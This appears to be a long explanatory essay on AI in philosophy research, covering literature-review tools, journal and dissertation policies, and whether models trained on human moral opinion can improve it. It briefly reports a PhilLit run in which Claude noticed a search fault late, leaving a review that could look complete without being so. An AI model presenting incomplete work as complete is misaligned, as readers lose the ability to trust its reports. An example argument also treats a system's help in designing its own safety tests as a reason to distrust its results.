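Human authors could use the same check. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, credits the best-known argument for philosophical AI tools to "Christopher Ontiveros and Gordon Clay" instead of Caleb Ontiveros and Graham Clay. A database lookup would have caught this error, but it would not catch a review that cited Timmerman's article correctly and misdescribed it as a defence of Singer.

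Himmelreich and Meyer say they do not know how accurate, complete or perceptive PhilLit's overviews are, and they planned two studies in which philosophers would test it on topics they already know well. They say a review costs $9 to $13. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who tried it right away, spent a little over $20 using a more expensive model throughout. On his first attempt, a set-up fault kept the tool from using one of its search services. Claude noticed the fault too late and used only the other sources, so the review could have looked complete to someone who didn't read the log.

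The announcement drew 75 comments on the Daily Nous site, many of them hostile. Alexei Kazakov asked whether a novelist would want an AI tool to read and summarise fiction for them. David Wallace answered that someone trying to cure cancer would want a summary of the research so far. He thought the disagreement was about why philosophers do research. If they do it to become better people, they should not use AI, and if they do it to increase human understanding, they should judge AI by its results. Another commenter replied that the two aims are hard to separate, because increasing human understanding requires people to become intellectually better.

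Daniel Weltman suggested asking a graduate student who has already reviewed the literature, which might also start a working relationship. Himmelreich said that in his experience this was very difficult.

One reader, Kelly Truelove, had ChatGPT predict the comments before showing it the real ones. According to Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*, ChatGPT predicted a mix of curiosity, cautious optimism and doubts about reliability. It missed the commenters who see finding and reading other people's work as part of doing philosophy rather than a chore that comes before it. Like the simulated survey participants, the predicted commenters were more moderate than the real ones.

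### An article that Claude mostly wrote

In July 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written largely by Claude. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes the division of labour in a guest post, *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, and compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

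Goldstein is the only listed author, and the acknowledgments at the end mention Claude. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, reports that Goldstein also included an account of how the work with Claude went. The editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, told Svensson that Claude was not a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow it. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, says that the journal published the article knowingly, hoping to raise questions such as whether journals should require more prominent disclosure.

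The journal knew how Goldstein had produced the paper and wanted a debate about it, so acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than usual. But the case does show that, with an expert choosing the thesis and catching the mistakes, a model can write most of an article that a good journal is willing to print. It is unclear how much the expert's contribution mattered, because nobody has compared the article with what Claude would have written for someone who knew less.

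The journal had wanted a debate, and Goldstein's post had more than 340 comments by late September. By then the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar shared. Journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. There are many other ways to share knowledge, but few ways to give talented people a credential.

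This reason would apply even if the machine's philosophy were excellent, so it does not conflict with an argument that the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos made about the policy at *Ethics*. He imagined a medical journal rejecting a paper that contains the cure for a deadly disease because an AI system wrote the paper, and asked how philosophy differs. Based on the policy, one could answer that the cure can be published elsewhere. But readers pay attention to journals partly because journals screen what they print, so an excellent machine-written argument on a personal website might go unread.

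In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom considers the more common case, in which a person remains the author and AI helps with ideas, objections, literature and prose. He thinks refusing this help is bad scholarship, like choosing the second-best statistical test, if experts comparing the versions blind would prefer the one written with it. He allows exceptions for people who think AI does too much harm in other ways. Some philosophers who answered Pinillos compared philosophy to a conversation or a game, and one said using AI would be like looking up the answer to the day's Wordle. The comparison suits someone who works on puzzles for pleasure, but it is hard to extend to Singer, who wrote to get food to refugees.

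### A system that keeps its arguments

As Loi points out, Clay and Ontiveros were optimistic about specialised research systems, whereas scholars mostly write with general-purpose models, as Goldstein did. Clay and Ontiveros's own project, Pensatura, is a specialised system that does more than assist a philosopher. It coordinates many AI tasks that read sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an answer, and it stores the results so that later inquiries can challenge or extend them. When it interprets a text, it keeps the passage and any rival readings. It also marks improvements to an argument as different from what the author argued, which would guard against the silent repair of bad arguments.

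Clay gives an example of a question that he wants it to answer. An AI laboratory has to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped to design the tests used to assess it. A stored argument about this might look like the following:

- Premise: The system helped to design the tests that it passed.
- Premise: A pass is weaker evidence of safety when the candidate helped to design the test.
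- Conclusion: The laboratory should not let the system work unsupervised.
- Support claim: The two premises together establish the conclusion.

A critic could accept both premises but object to the support claim, because weaker evidence may still be enough if the work is harmless. Someone could answer by adding a premise about how strong the evidence must be. Pensatura translates arguments into formal language and checks them with Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. With the new premise added, Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows, and the dispute would be entirely about that premise. The prototype also has tools for assessing probabilities, which may suit such an argument better because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree.

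Everything publicly known about how well Pensatura works comes from its makers. Clay says the prototype is more impressive than he ever imagined in 2019, when he first got access to an early language model, but his post, written with help from an AI, reports no test of the prototype's answers. He sensibly asks philosophers to help define what would count as success, so there is not yet an agreed standard to measure the system against. So far, the system deals only with philosophical questions about AI research.

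Pensatura already uses about 2 billion tokens a day, counting both what the models read and what they write. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is as much text as 190,000 articles of 8,000 words each. Clay expects the figure to reach hundreds of billions of tokens a day by the end of March 2027.

### Tests of machine philosophy

In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser ran the best-known early test of whether people can tell a philosopher from an AI imitation. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten questions to both Dennett and the model. Participants saw Dennett's answer to each question alongside the model's first four and had to pick his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the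 time, well short of the 80% the researchers had expected, and on two questions the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than his. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and newer models would presumably be harder to tell from Dennett. But the test measured resemblance to him, so a model could pass by reproducing his tone and favourite examples without offering anything worth believing, while one with a brilliant new view would fail.

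The three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars tested more directly how philosophers evaluate AI's answers. In interviews, they moved from resisting generative AI to accepting it as a tool, and then to a principled criticism based on understanding, embodiment and responsibility. They consistently denied that it had any philosophical standing. But when they rated answers without knowing the source, they credited the AI's answers with a kind of originality usually associated with human philosophers. The researchers describe this mismatch as a failure to update expectations as the systems improved. Weinberg mentions a less flattering interpretation, that philosophers were moving the goalposts, and suspects that both explanations are partly right.

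The two sets of judgments can also both be reasonable. A scholar may think an answer contains an original idea and still deny that its source understands it, just as someone might admire a chess program's move without thinking the program enjoys chess. Sixteen people are too few to show how common the mismatch is.

A larger trial, the AI Philosophy Competition, is under way. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invited mainly AI-generated essays on any philosophical topic, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. Entrants could submit up to three, each with a report on how they had produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The first prize is $3,000, and there is a separate pool of $5,000 for creative methods. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

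The reports may be more informative than the winning essays. A prize picks the best result from many attempts, so it can show what a skilled user can get from a model but not what a typical user will. The judges will also know that AI wrote most of every entry, and unless someone includes essays written by humans, they cannot say how the winners compare with ordinary journal articles.

### What happens at the journals

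Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports an estimate by Max Noichl that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Noichl says that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false positives one accepts. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human papers would give a rate of 5% even if nobody had used AI.

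Unaided readers are unreliable too. In a comment on another Daily Nous post, Matthew Braham shared a test that asked people to pick out AI-written hotel reviews. His colleagues got between 53% and 66% right, when guessing would presumably have given about 50%. AI writing should be easier to detect in philosophy papers, which are longer and less formulaic.

A more serious problem for editors is a bad paper that reads well. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says that AI gives articles a sheen, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Editors have long treated clumsy writing as a quick sign of weak reasoning. If every submission is fluent, they have to read further before rejecting one, and some journals are receiving large numbers of AI-generated papers. The Prindle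 Institute (2026) attributes a case connected with the *Journal of Medical Ethics* to a breakdown in quality control, and worries that the language of ethics can make unreliable factual claims look respectable.

Referees use AI as well. One philosopher concluded some time after receiving a referee's report that it must have been written by AI, and detection programs also flagged it. An editor who receives such a report wrongly thinks that an expert, rather than a model, has judged the paper. A commenter on Daily Nous who referees papers felt that they ought to use substantial help from AI to write reports faster. Another, who writes more than 20 reports a year, said he would stop refereeing if he received too many chatbot-written papers. He also doubted that AI would make philosophers more productive, because peer review is the slow stage and extra papers only lengthen the queue.

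In December 2025 the journal *Ethics*, whose editor had ruled out AI authorship, announced a policy requiring authors to disclose any AI-generated text or images in a submission and say "which tools were used and how". In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, one philosopher said he had first thought the policy treated any sentence copied from a model as plagiarism. He later took it to mean only some copying, which would not include asking a model to shorten his own rough paragraph. He was still unsure how the disclosure rule applied, for example to the diagrams in one of his recent papers.

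Rules requiring disclosure of AI use are hard to enforce and put honest authors at a disadvantage. A commenter on Daily Nous cited a study by He and Bu that found only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed any use of AI. Another thought that admitting it would ruin an author's chances because so many editors and referees are hostile. A third, Eli Alshanetsky, argued that a rule requiring human authorship would rest on promises and editors' hunches. Journals can enforce rules against plagiarism by tracing copied text to its source, but they can't do this with new sentences written by a model. Editors would come to rely on people they know, and anonymous review would suffer.

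Some philosophers propose that journals openly accept AI-written papers, each with a human sponsor who answers for it. Requiring a sponsor would limit the number of submissions, and readers could learn something about a paper from who sponsored it. However, a sponsor with little to lose could still put forward dozens of papers.

The Marc Sanders Foundation hopes that the profession will agree on a common response to AI in research. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the foundation will hold a conference at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027. Attendees will include the editors of *Ethics*, *Mind*, *The Philosophical Review* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, as well as academic presses and copyright scholars. Kenny Easwaran doubts that such a large and varied community can or should coordinate, and would prefer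 smaller groups to try different rules without undercutting one another. Because authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal, different rules would partly sort papers by how their authors wrote them.

### Students and their teachers

A student's essay raises a different problem from a journal article, because teachers assign it to help the student learn to think, not because anyone needs the essay itself. If Wallace's advice is to judge by results, the result that matters in teaching is what the student can do after writing the essay.

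The most systematic figures concern doctoral students. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, asked the economists Gross, Shvadron and Zhang to repeat for philosophy their analysis of science and engineering dissertations in the United States. They ran dissertation abstracts through a detection program and counted those in which it attributed more than 2% of the text to AI.

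| Year of dissertation | Philosophy abstracts containing AI writing |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 7.8% |
| 2026 (about a quarter of the expected total) | 11.1% |

The share in science and engineering for 2026 was 29%. The figures don't distinguish students who used AI to polish an abstract from those who used it to write a whole dissertation, although the researchers found that in the sciences, AI writing in the abstract was a good indicator of AI writing in the full text. The team's search by department also missed many philosophy dissertations, including nearly all of those from Stanford, probably because the database's department information is missing or recorded differently for some of them.

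In one study of science graduates, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely than others from the same programme and year to go into academic research. The researchers worry that AI is replacing work through which people become experts. But students who already plan to leave for industry may care less about writing every sentence themselves, and the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

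Assessment is changing as well. In an experiment with his own ethics exam, Braham had Claude write model answers from his lecture scripts, draw up a marking scheme and mark 49 answers to one short question. He concluded that Claude had marked better than he had, because he had missed things, favoured neat handwriting and gone through lenient and harsh spells. One examiner's own judgement that the machine was right is weak evidence, and a 30-word answer is much easier to mark than an essay. Braham did not want fully automatic marking, and suggested checking a sample or marking everything twice. Either would work only if the person marked before seeing the machine's mark.

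Philosophy departments are starting to write rules on AI use. Daily Nous' *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?* (2026) reports that Edinburgh's philosophy department has adopted a policy on students' use of AI in its courses, and asks other departments whom such a policy should govern and whether they have the authority to make one. Weinberg advises departments that want strict limits on AI use in dissertations to set them soon, before unrestricted use becomes normal. He imagines deans asking why they should fund years of writing that a student with AI could finish in months. Departments could answer more easily with evidence of what students learn in those years.

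### Whether money can buy philosophical progress

Pensatura's appetite for computing is an example of what Strohmaier expects for philosophy as a whole. His argument for capital-intensive philosophy runs roughly like this:

1. Philosophical questions depend on one another. A question in metaphysics may turn on issues in the theory of meaning, the theory of knowledge or physics.
2. AI systems can follow these connections on a scale that people cannot. They can find relevant claims in distant debates, put published theories into formal language and search for counterexamples.
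3. There is always another counterexample to try or another way of combining judgments, so more computing gives better results.
4. Computing costs money, so progress will depend increasingly on capital.

Strohmaier assumes only the technology that the leading laboratories already have. He points to a model that disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and a system that found a new way to multiply matrices, and he thinks this much inventiveness is enough. He concedes that there is not yet a well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, that AI systems' prose is often atrocious, and that they tend to dwell on minor technical points. He sees the best prospects in fields like decision theory and formal epistemology, where a program can check some of the results. Elsewhere, AI could still help establish which positions people can reach by rational reflection.

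The third step is the weakest for ethics. In the counterexample game, definitions stopped getting more accurate after the second repair, and extra reasoning barely helped models to judge conceptual arguments. Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and a better search might improve the results, but somebody would still have to judge what it finds. If a system produced a thousand counterexamples to Singer's principle and a person spent five minutes on each, checking them would take about 83 hours. Where no program can do the checking, more computing makes expert time scarcer, and labour would still limit the discipline.

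Some critics also object that spending on AI would replace paid work and training. Leiter Reports (2026) notes that the "grunt work" some philosophers are glad to hand over to AI is one of the few sources of income for graduate students. Weltman, writing about PhilLit, warned that AI companies are losing money and may one day charge ten times as much. Philosophy would have to pay those prices if it had stopped training people to search the literature.

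A deeper objection is that philosophy aims at understanding, which nobody can get ready-made. In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, the Estonian philosopher Laas accepts that a model might produce satisfying answers, but says that in science, as in philosophy, we look for understanding as well as solutions. If nobody understands how an AI-discovered cancer drug works, we have nobody to turn to when it goes wrong. He adds that the source of an answer can matter. When Epicurus writes that pleasure is the point of life, he speaks from the experience of a mortal being like his readers, which gives them some hope that his answer will work for them.

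Wallace's test was to replace "philosophy" with "oncology" in any claim about research and see if the claim still sounds plausible. Nobody thinks cancer research exists to improve cancer researchers. Moral philosophy is only partly like oncology. The refugees in 1971 would have eaten just as well if donors had given without understanding Singer's argument. But philosophers seldom accept a conclusion because someone has published it. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) summarises a paper by Lewis Ross, who says most publications seem to increase philosophical disagreement. He finds progress in small research communities instead, and thinks outsiders can sometimes rely on their findings. If he is right, a system offering philosophy on demand would need something like a community of people who have checked its arguments and will defend them.

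### Expert authorship as evidence

In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous), Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to prefer human-written philosophy, whatever philosophy is for. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have little time and often cannot check every detail, so they need evidence about which texts deserve attention. Expert authorship is such evidence, because an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. An expert's approval of a model's draft is a poor substitute, because someone who is nodding along will accept a word that is only roughly right.

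A Daily Nous reader said that when a passage by Claude was hard to follow, they had no confidence that it made sense. They had always struggled through difficult human writing because they believed it would be worth the effort.

Dale Miller objected that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is already strong evidence, so readers of a published paper need not care much who wrote it. Invented numbers show when he is right. Suppose that 30% of papers by experts are worth reading, compared with 5% of papers by machines. Two journals each accept half of the papers that are worth reading. The lenient one also accepts 5% of the others, and the strict one accepts 0.5%. For an expert's paper in the lenient journal, the chance that it is worth reading is

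0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.81

| Author | Worth reading before review | After the lenient journal accepts it | After the strict journal accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30% | 81% | 98% |
| Machine | 5% | 34% | 84% |

Strict review makes authorship matter much less, as Miller says, but lenient review leaves a large gap. Another commenter thought that published papers vary dramatically in quality even at some top journals, which suggests that review at real journals is closer to lenient. A flood of submissions would exhaust referees and make review more lenient still.

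The case for human authorship therefore depends on how good machine-written papers are, and it would disappear if the 5% rose to 30%. It also depends on readers knowing who wrote what. Authors who would lose readers by admitting that a model helped them have a reason to keep quiet, and the more such authors there are, the less readers can learn from a human name on a paper.

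## Testing whether AI trained on human moral opinion can improve it

A language model learns its ethics from people, through its training text and the ratings used in post-training. Some critics conclude that its moral views can only repeat human opinion. This worry about circular reasoning combines three separate arguments, about what a model can learn from people, how people could check it, and what happens when later models learn from its output.

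### Whether a model can rise above its training text

The simplest argument runs like this:

1. A language model gets all its moral views from human opinion.
2. A system that gets all its moral views from a body of opinion cannot reach better views than that opinion already contains.
3. Therefore, a language model cannot improve human moral opinion.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Human opinion includes Singer's essay as well as the views of people who have never heard of it, so a model could improve most people's opinions just by passing on the best ones. Premise 2 is also doubtful.

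The philosopher Shannon Vallor has given the best-known defence of a similar view. Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) compares today's AI systems to mirrors that point backward. She told Nautilus that a mirror does not duplicate a face, because the reflection has no warmth or depth. A Stanford Social Innovation Review piece, also titled *The AI Mirror*, quotes her claim that the algorithms are "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past". She fears that people who rely on these mirrors to know themselves will end up like Narcissus, unable to leave his reflection. In a review of the book, Lee (2025) argues that the main danger is mistaking a projection of the past for an account of what people could become.

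A model trained on human moral opinion may repeat past moral errors, because pretraining rewards it for reproducing patterns in old text. But those patterns include people's arguments against the customs of their own time, so the model won't necessarily repeat those errors.

One of three replies to premise 2 is that it would rule out human reformers too. They also started with inherited beliefs, and some still improved on them. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people improving their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

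Another reply is that showing someone an inconsistency in their views requires no new moral premise. A third is that combining familiar reasons can lead to an unfamiliar conclusion. Singer started from a judgment that nearly everyone shares, that we should save a child drowning in a pond, combined it with facts about relief organisations, and reached a conclusion that most people reject.

### A model that has read nothing after 1687

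Suppose developers train a model only on English texts from 1600 to 1687, when English merchants were selling enslaved Africans in the colonies and few writers objected. To make the test harder, the developers remove those objections.

In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery using ideas that this model would also have. They cited the rule that we should treat others as we would like to be treated. They also pointed out that people at sea were terrified of being captured by Turkish ships and sold as slaves, and asked how Christians who did the same were any better. Their argument was roughly:

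1. We should treat others as we would want them to treat us.
2. We would not want anyone to seize us and sell us for life.
3. Therefore, we should not seize other people and sell them for life.

Few English readers would have disputed either premise. A model trained on their sermons and travel stories could therefore produce this argument, but it probably wouldn't do so unprompted. Pretraining favours likely continuations, and a text from 1680 about sugar plantations was unlikely to continue with an objection to slavery. Post-training with raters from 1687 would have made an objection even less likely. A user would have to ask which common practices broke rules that English writers accepted.

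A planter could answer the Germantown argument by saying that "others" means fellow Christians. That would make his views consistent, which shows that people can also reach consistency by giving up their best judgments. The Quakers' yearly meeting declined to take a position on the protest and did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776.

The replies to premise 2 fail completely when every starting judgment errs in the same direction. If all the writers had also believed that the golden rule covered only their own nation, that captives deserved slavery, and that Africans did not grieve for their children, there would have been no inconsistency to expose. Combining their beliefs would only have produced more defences of slavery.

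People can revise their moral views in response to new experiences. John Woolman, later a leading Quaker abolitionist, traced his opposition to slavery to the day his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. A model that learns only from text has no such experiences, and the people who could describe them best left few texts. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that the surviving record over-represents literate and well-connected people (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig, et al., 2026).

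### What experiments with historical models have found

Telling a current model to pretend it is 1687 is a poor test because its knowledge of what came later leaks into its answers. Researchers have tried two other approaches.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) further trained Meta's Llama 3 models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st. The resulting 18 models simulated the people of each century. It then tested whether an AI system learning from these simulated people could keep up with changing values, predict them, and influence them for the better. One method adjusted the system to each century's preferences in turn. Another extrapolated the trend, so that if support for some answer had risen from 40% to 50%, it might aim for 60%.

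The simplest form of extrapolation never got the best score. On the prediction task, a more elaborate form scored higher than following each century's preferences with one kind of post-training (29.5 to 23.3), but lower with another (30.1 to 31.7). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say the simulated people reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Llama 3 was also trained on modern text before any 17th-century sermons, so an objection to slavery from its 17th-century version would prove little.

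The other approach is to train a model from scratch on dated text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from before 1913 and limited its later instruction training to vocabulary from historical documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models for Polish and lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Talkie, one of the largest, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930.

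All these cutoffs come after the abolition of slavery in the United States, so the training texts include the arguments of the abolitionists who won. These texts also cover a long period. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that Talkie, when asked who was president, once named Buchanan and said that Lincoln was expected to succeed him.

Moving the cutoff back to 1687 would leave much less text. The collection of early English books in *ProgressGym* contains about 7 billion characters, roughly a hundredth of what Talkie learned from. A model trained on so little might miss the Germantown argument because it couldn't write any coherent argument. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that even with 19th-century text, models trained only on historical sources could not compete with commercial ones at writing freely about the period.

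The experiment by Yakura and colleagues comes closest to the slavery test. They had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either Talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. The two models gave opposite verdicts on 10 of 12 contested practices. Talkie's verdict on interracial marriage, for example, was that it was unsuccessful because racial differences prevented harmony.

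Participants often pointed out that Talkie endorsed equality in general but not in its judgments about particular groups. The old texts therefore contained a principle that could be used to criticize their own prejudices, but in this experiment people born decades later made that criticism. The experiment did not test whether Talkie could find the inconsistencies itself. The researchers also used one fixed verdict per question, usually the one Talkie gave most often. When asked repeatedly about euthanasia and spanking children, Talkie gave answers on both sides, so someone who asked only once could miss a dissenting view that the model had also learned.

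The conversations changed people's opinions, though not by persuading them to adopt Talkie's. At first, participants thought people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. After talking to Talkie, they no longer saw this gap, while the views of those who talked to GPT-5.5 hardly changed. But the Talkie group were not significantly more likely than the others to say they had reconsidered their own values. The researchers measured these effects within minutes of the conversations, and participants had mostly asked about subjects on which they expected old attitudes to be shocking.

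### Whether we can check a model with the judgments it should correct

Suppose that some model did have better moral views than ours. A second argument says that we could never find out:

1. To learn whether a model's moral views are better than ours, we have to compare them with a standard.
2. Our only standard is our own moral judgments.
3. Whenever the model disagrees with those judgments, we have to count it as wrong.
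4. Therefore, we could never find that its views are better than ours.

Premise 3 is the weakest, although researchers often follow it in practice. Suppose Maya answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions and gets 80 right. An adviser that got all 100 right would score 80% on agreement with her, while a program that copied her answers would score 100%. Measuring Delphi's moral quality by its agreement with crowdworkers has the same defect. *ProgressGym* counts closeness to the values of later centuries as progress, so a system that followed its society into greater cruelty could score well.

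Maya could avoid this by trusting the adviser whenever they disagree, but that would be a mistake philosophers call bootstrapping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains it with an example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time it shows "full", she notes that the gauge reads full and the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is reliable. It may well be, but her notes are no evidence of it, because she would have written the same ones about a broken gauge. Maya would make the same mistake if she adopted the adviser's answers to ten questions and then scored it as right on all ten. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such procedures to testing a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest.

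Some circularity is unavoidable. William Alston argued that nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without using beliefs that come from perception. He thought such an argument could justify trusting perception, provided that perception is in fact reliable. But one could say the same about crystal-ball gazing, so the argument does not help anyone decide which sources to trust. Stewart Cohen held that a source gives us knowledge only if we know it to be reliable. If we have to know this before relying on the source, we need a second source to establish it, a third to establish that the second is reliable, and so on, and we end up knowing nothing. Under that requirement, neither people nor machines could have moral knowledge.

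A language model is easier to check than perception as a whole, just as Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* against banning bootstrapping altogether, because fairly modest restrictions are enough to prevent the problem. One plausible restriction is to count a check only if it could have gone against the source, which Roxanne's could not, because she compared the gauge only with its own readings.

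Maya can meet this condition by treating each of the 20 disagreements as an open question. She tests the adviser's reasons against her other judgments, such as her general views about promises. If she comes to accept 15 of its answers for reasons she can explain to someone else, she has evidence that it corrected her. Reasons that rest on claims she finds false would count against it. She still relies on her own judgment, but not on the judgments in dispute. The method would fail if all her judgments were wrong in the same way, or if the adviser could persuade her with bad reasons.

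### Whether models end up learning from one another

The third argument is about training data:

1. People publish moral arguments written by language models.
2. Developers train later models on published text.
3. A model that learns from earlier models' text learns nothing new and repeats their mistakes.
4. Therefore, as such text accumulates, models' moral views will increasingly repeat those of earlier models.

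The first two premises are plausible, and premise 3 is true of text that nobody checks. But a person may check the text, as Goldstein did with the article that Claude mostly wrote. A later model can also learn from a machine-made counterexample that philosophers have examined and kept.

Unchecked text can make a majority look larger than it is. Suppose that 60% of human writers think some act is permissible, and that models always give the majority answer. If models write 10% of the new texts, the share that call the act permissible is

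0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%

If models write half the texts, the share is 80%, even though none of the human writers has changed their mind. Readers who treat the extra texts as independent support would become more confident without any new reason. This effect is separate from any narrowing in people's own writing. Qiu and colleagues worry about "lock-in", in which AI systems entrench a society's current moral errors by learning them and teaching them back.

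Text written before language models existed avoids this problem if researchers handle it carefully. Talkie's developers did not use modern AI tools to convert scanned pages into text, because such tools can insert present-day facts.

### Checks a user can make

Suppose that Maya asks a model whether it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms. She can guard against all three kinds of circularity with a few checks:

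1. **She asks for a conflict in her own views before asking for a verdict.** The model might reply that she condemns people who hurt dogs for pleasure, but pays for pigs to suffer because she likes bacon. She doesn't have to trust the model to see whether she holds both views, and she can decide for herself which to change.
2. **She checks something that could count against the model.** If its argument depends on how farmers keep pigs, she can look that up. Asking the model whether it is sure would be like Roxanne looking at the gauge again.
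3. **She tries the same reasoning on slavery in 1687.** If the model defends buying the meat because it is legal, customary and important to the economy, the same reasons would have defended the slave trade. The practice might still be permissible, but these reasons do little to show it.
4. **She counts sources instead of texts.** She traces each reason to the earliest human author she can find, and treats ten articles that repeat it as one source unless they add evidence.
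5. **She asks who is missing from the record.** Enslaved people wrote very little of what survives from 1687, and pigs write nothing. Maya can read studies of pain in pigs or visit a farm. This may reveal an error that all the texts share, but she has to suspect that someone is missing before she will look.

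## Limiting shared errors and the narrowing of moral opinion

Checks like these can protect one careful user. But when millions of people ask the same model about factory farms, a mistake that gets past the checks reaches all of them, and they all miss the arguments the model leaves out.

### One adviser for everybody

Suppose 101 citizens vote on whether to ban factory farms, and one answer is right. If each has a 60% chance of choosing it, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group has a more reliable majority, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out.

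Now suppose every member adopts the answer of the same model, which is right 80% of the time. Each member's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but they all vote the same way, so the majority is right only when the model is. The chance of a wrong decision therefore rises from 2% to 20%.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the members are deciding. The shared adviser halves the average number of mistakes if each member is choosing what to have for dinner, but if they are choosing a law, the assembly becomes ten times as likely to choose wrongly. The members also make their mistakes together, so when the model is wrong, nobody in the assembly holds the right view and could argue for it.

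People seldom follow an adviser every time. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, describes a standard way to represent this, in which each voter adopts an opinion leader's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgment. For the assembly, this gives:

| How often members follow the model | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% |
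| One time in ten | 62% | 96% |
| One time in four | 65% | 83% |
| Half the time | 70% | 80% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

Most of the loss occurs even when members follow the model only occasionally. When the model is wrong, a member who follows it one time in four is right only 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of the time, so the majority will probably be wrong too. The threshold is one time in six, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. Below that rate, a large enough assembly is almost certain to be right even when the model is wrong. Above it, adding members cannot make the assembly more reliable than the model. Karge's formula gives the same threshold. He also shows that if the leader is only as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two voters' answers is the square of the probability of following. At the threshold that is 1/36, or about 0.03, which would be hard to notice in a poll.

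The calculation assumes two options, one of them right, and members who are equally good judges and independent apart from the model. If there are no moral truths, "right" has to mean something like "acceptable to the members after full reflection". Real citizens have also grown up with the same schools and newspapers, which makes their judgments less independent, so 98% is too optimistic. If each member were right only 40% of the time, as might have been true of an assembly of English merchants voting on slavery in 1687, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time. In that case, a single adviser who was right 80% of the time would be far better.

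Using several advisers could improve the assembly's judgment and preserve some of its independence. If equal numbers of members follow each of five models, and each model is right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three models are, which is 94% of the time if the models err independently. But models often err on the same questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. It reports correlations of between 0.74 and 0.82 in the models' errors, and suggests overlapping training text and similar post-training as causes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question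 wrong chose the same wrong answer. Nobody can measure correlated error directly in ethics, which has no answer key like the ones these studies used, but models that learn from similar text and similar raters probably share moral mistakes as well.

### Evidence that arguments are narrowing

Homogenization can do harm even when the shared verdict is right, because people lose the arguments that would correct them on the next question. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared essays by five models with 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Other human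 writers discussed religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between societies.

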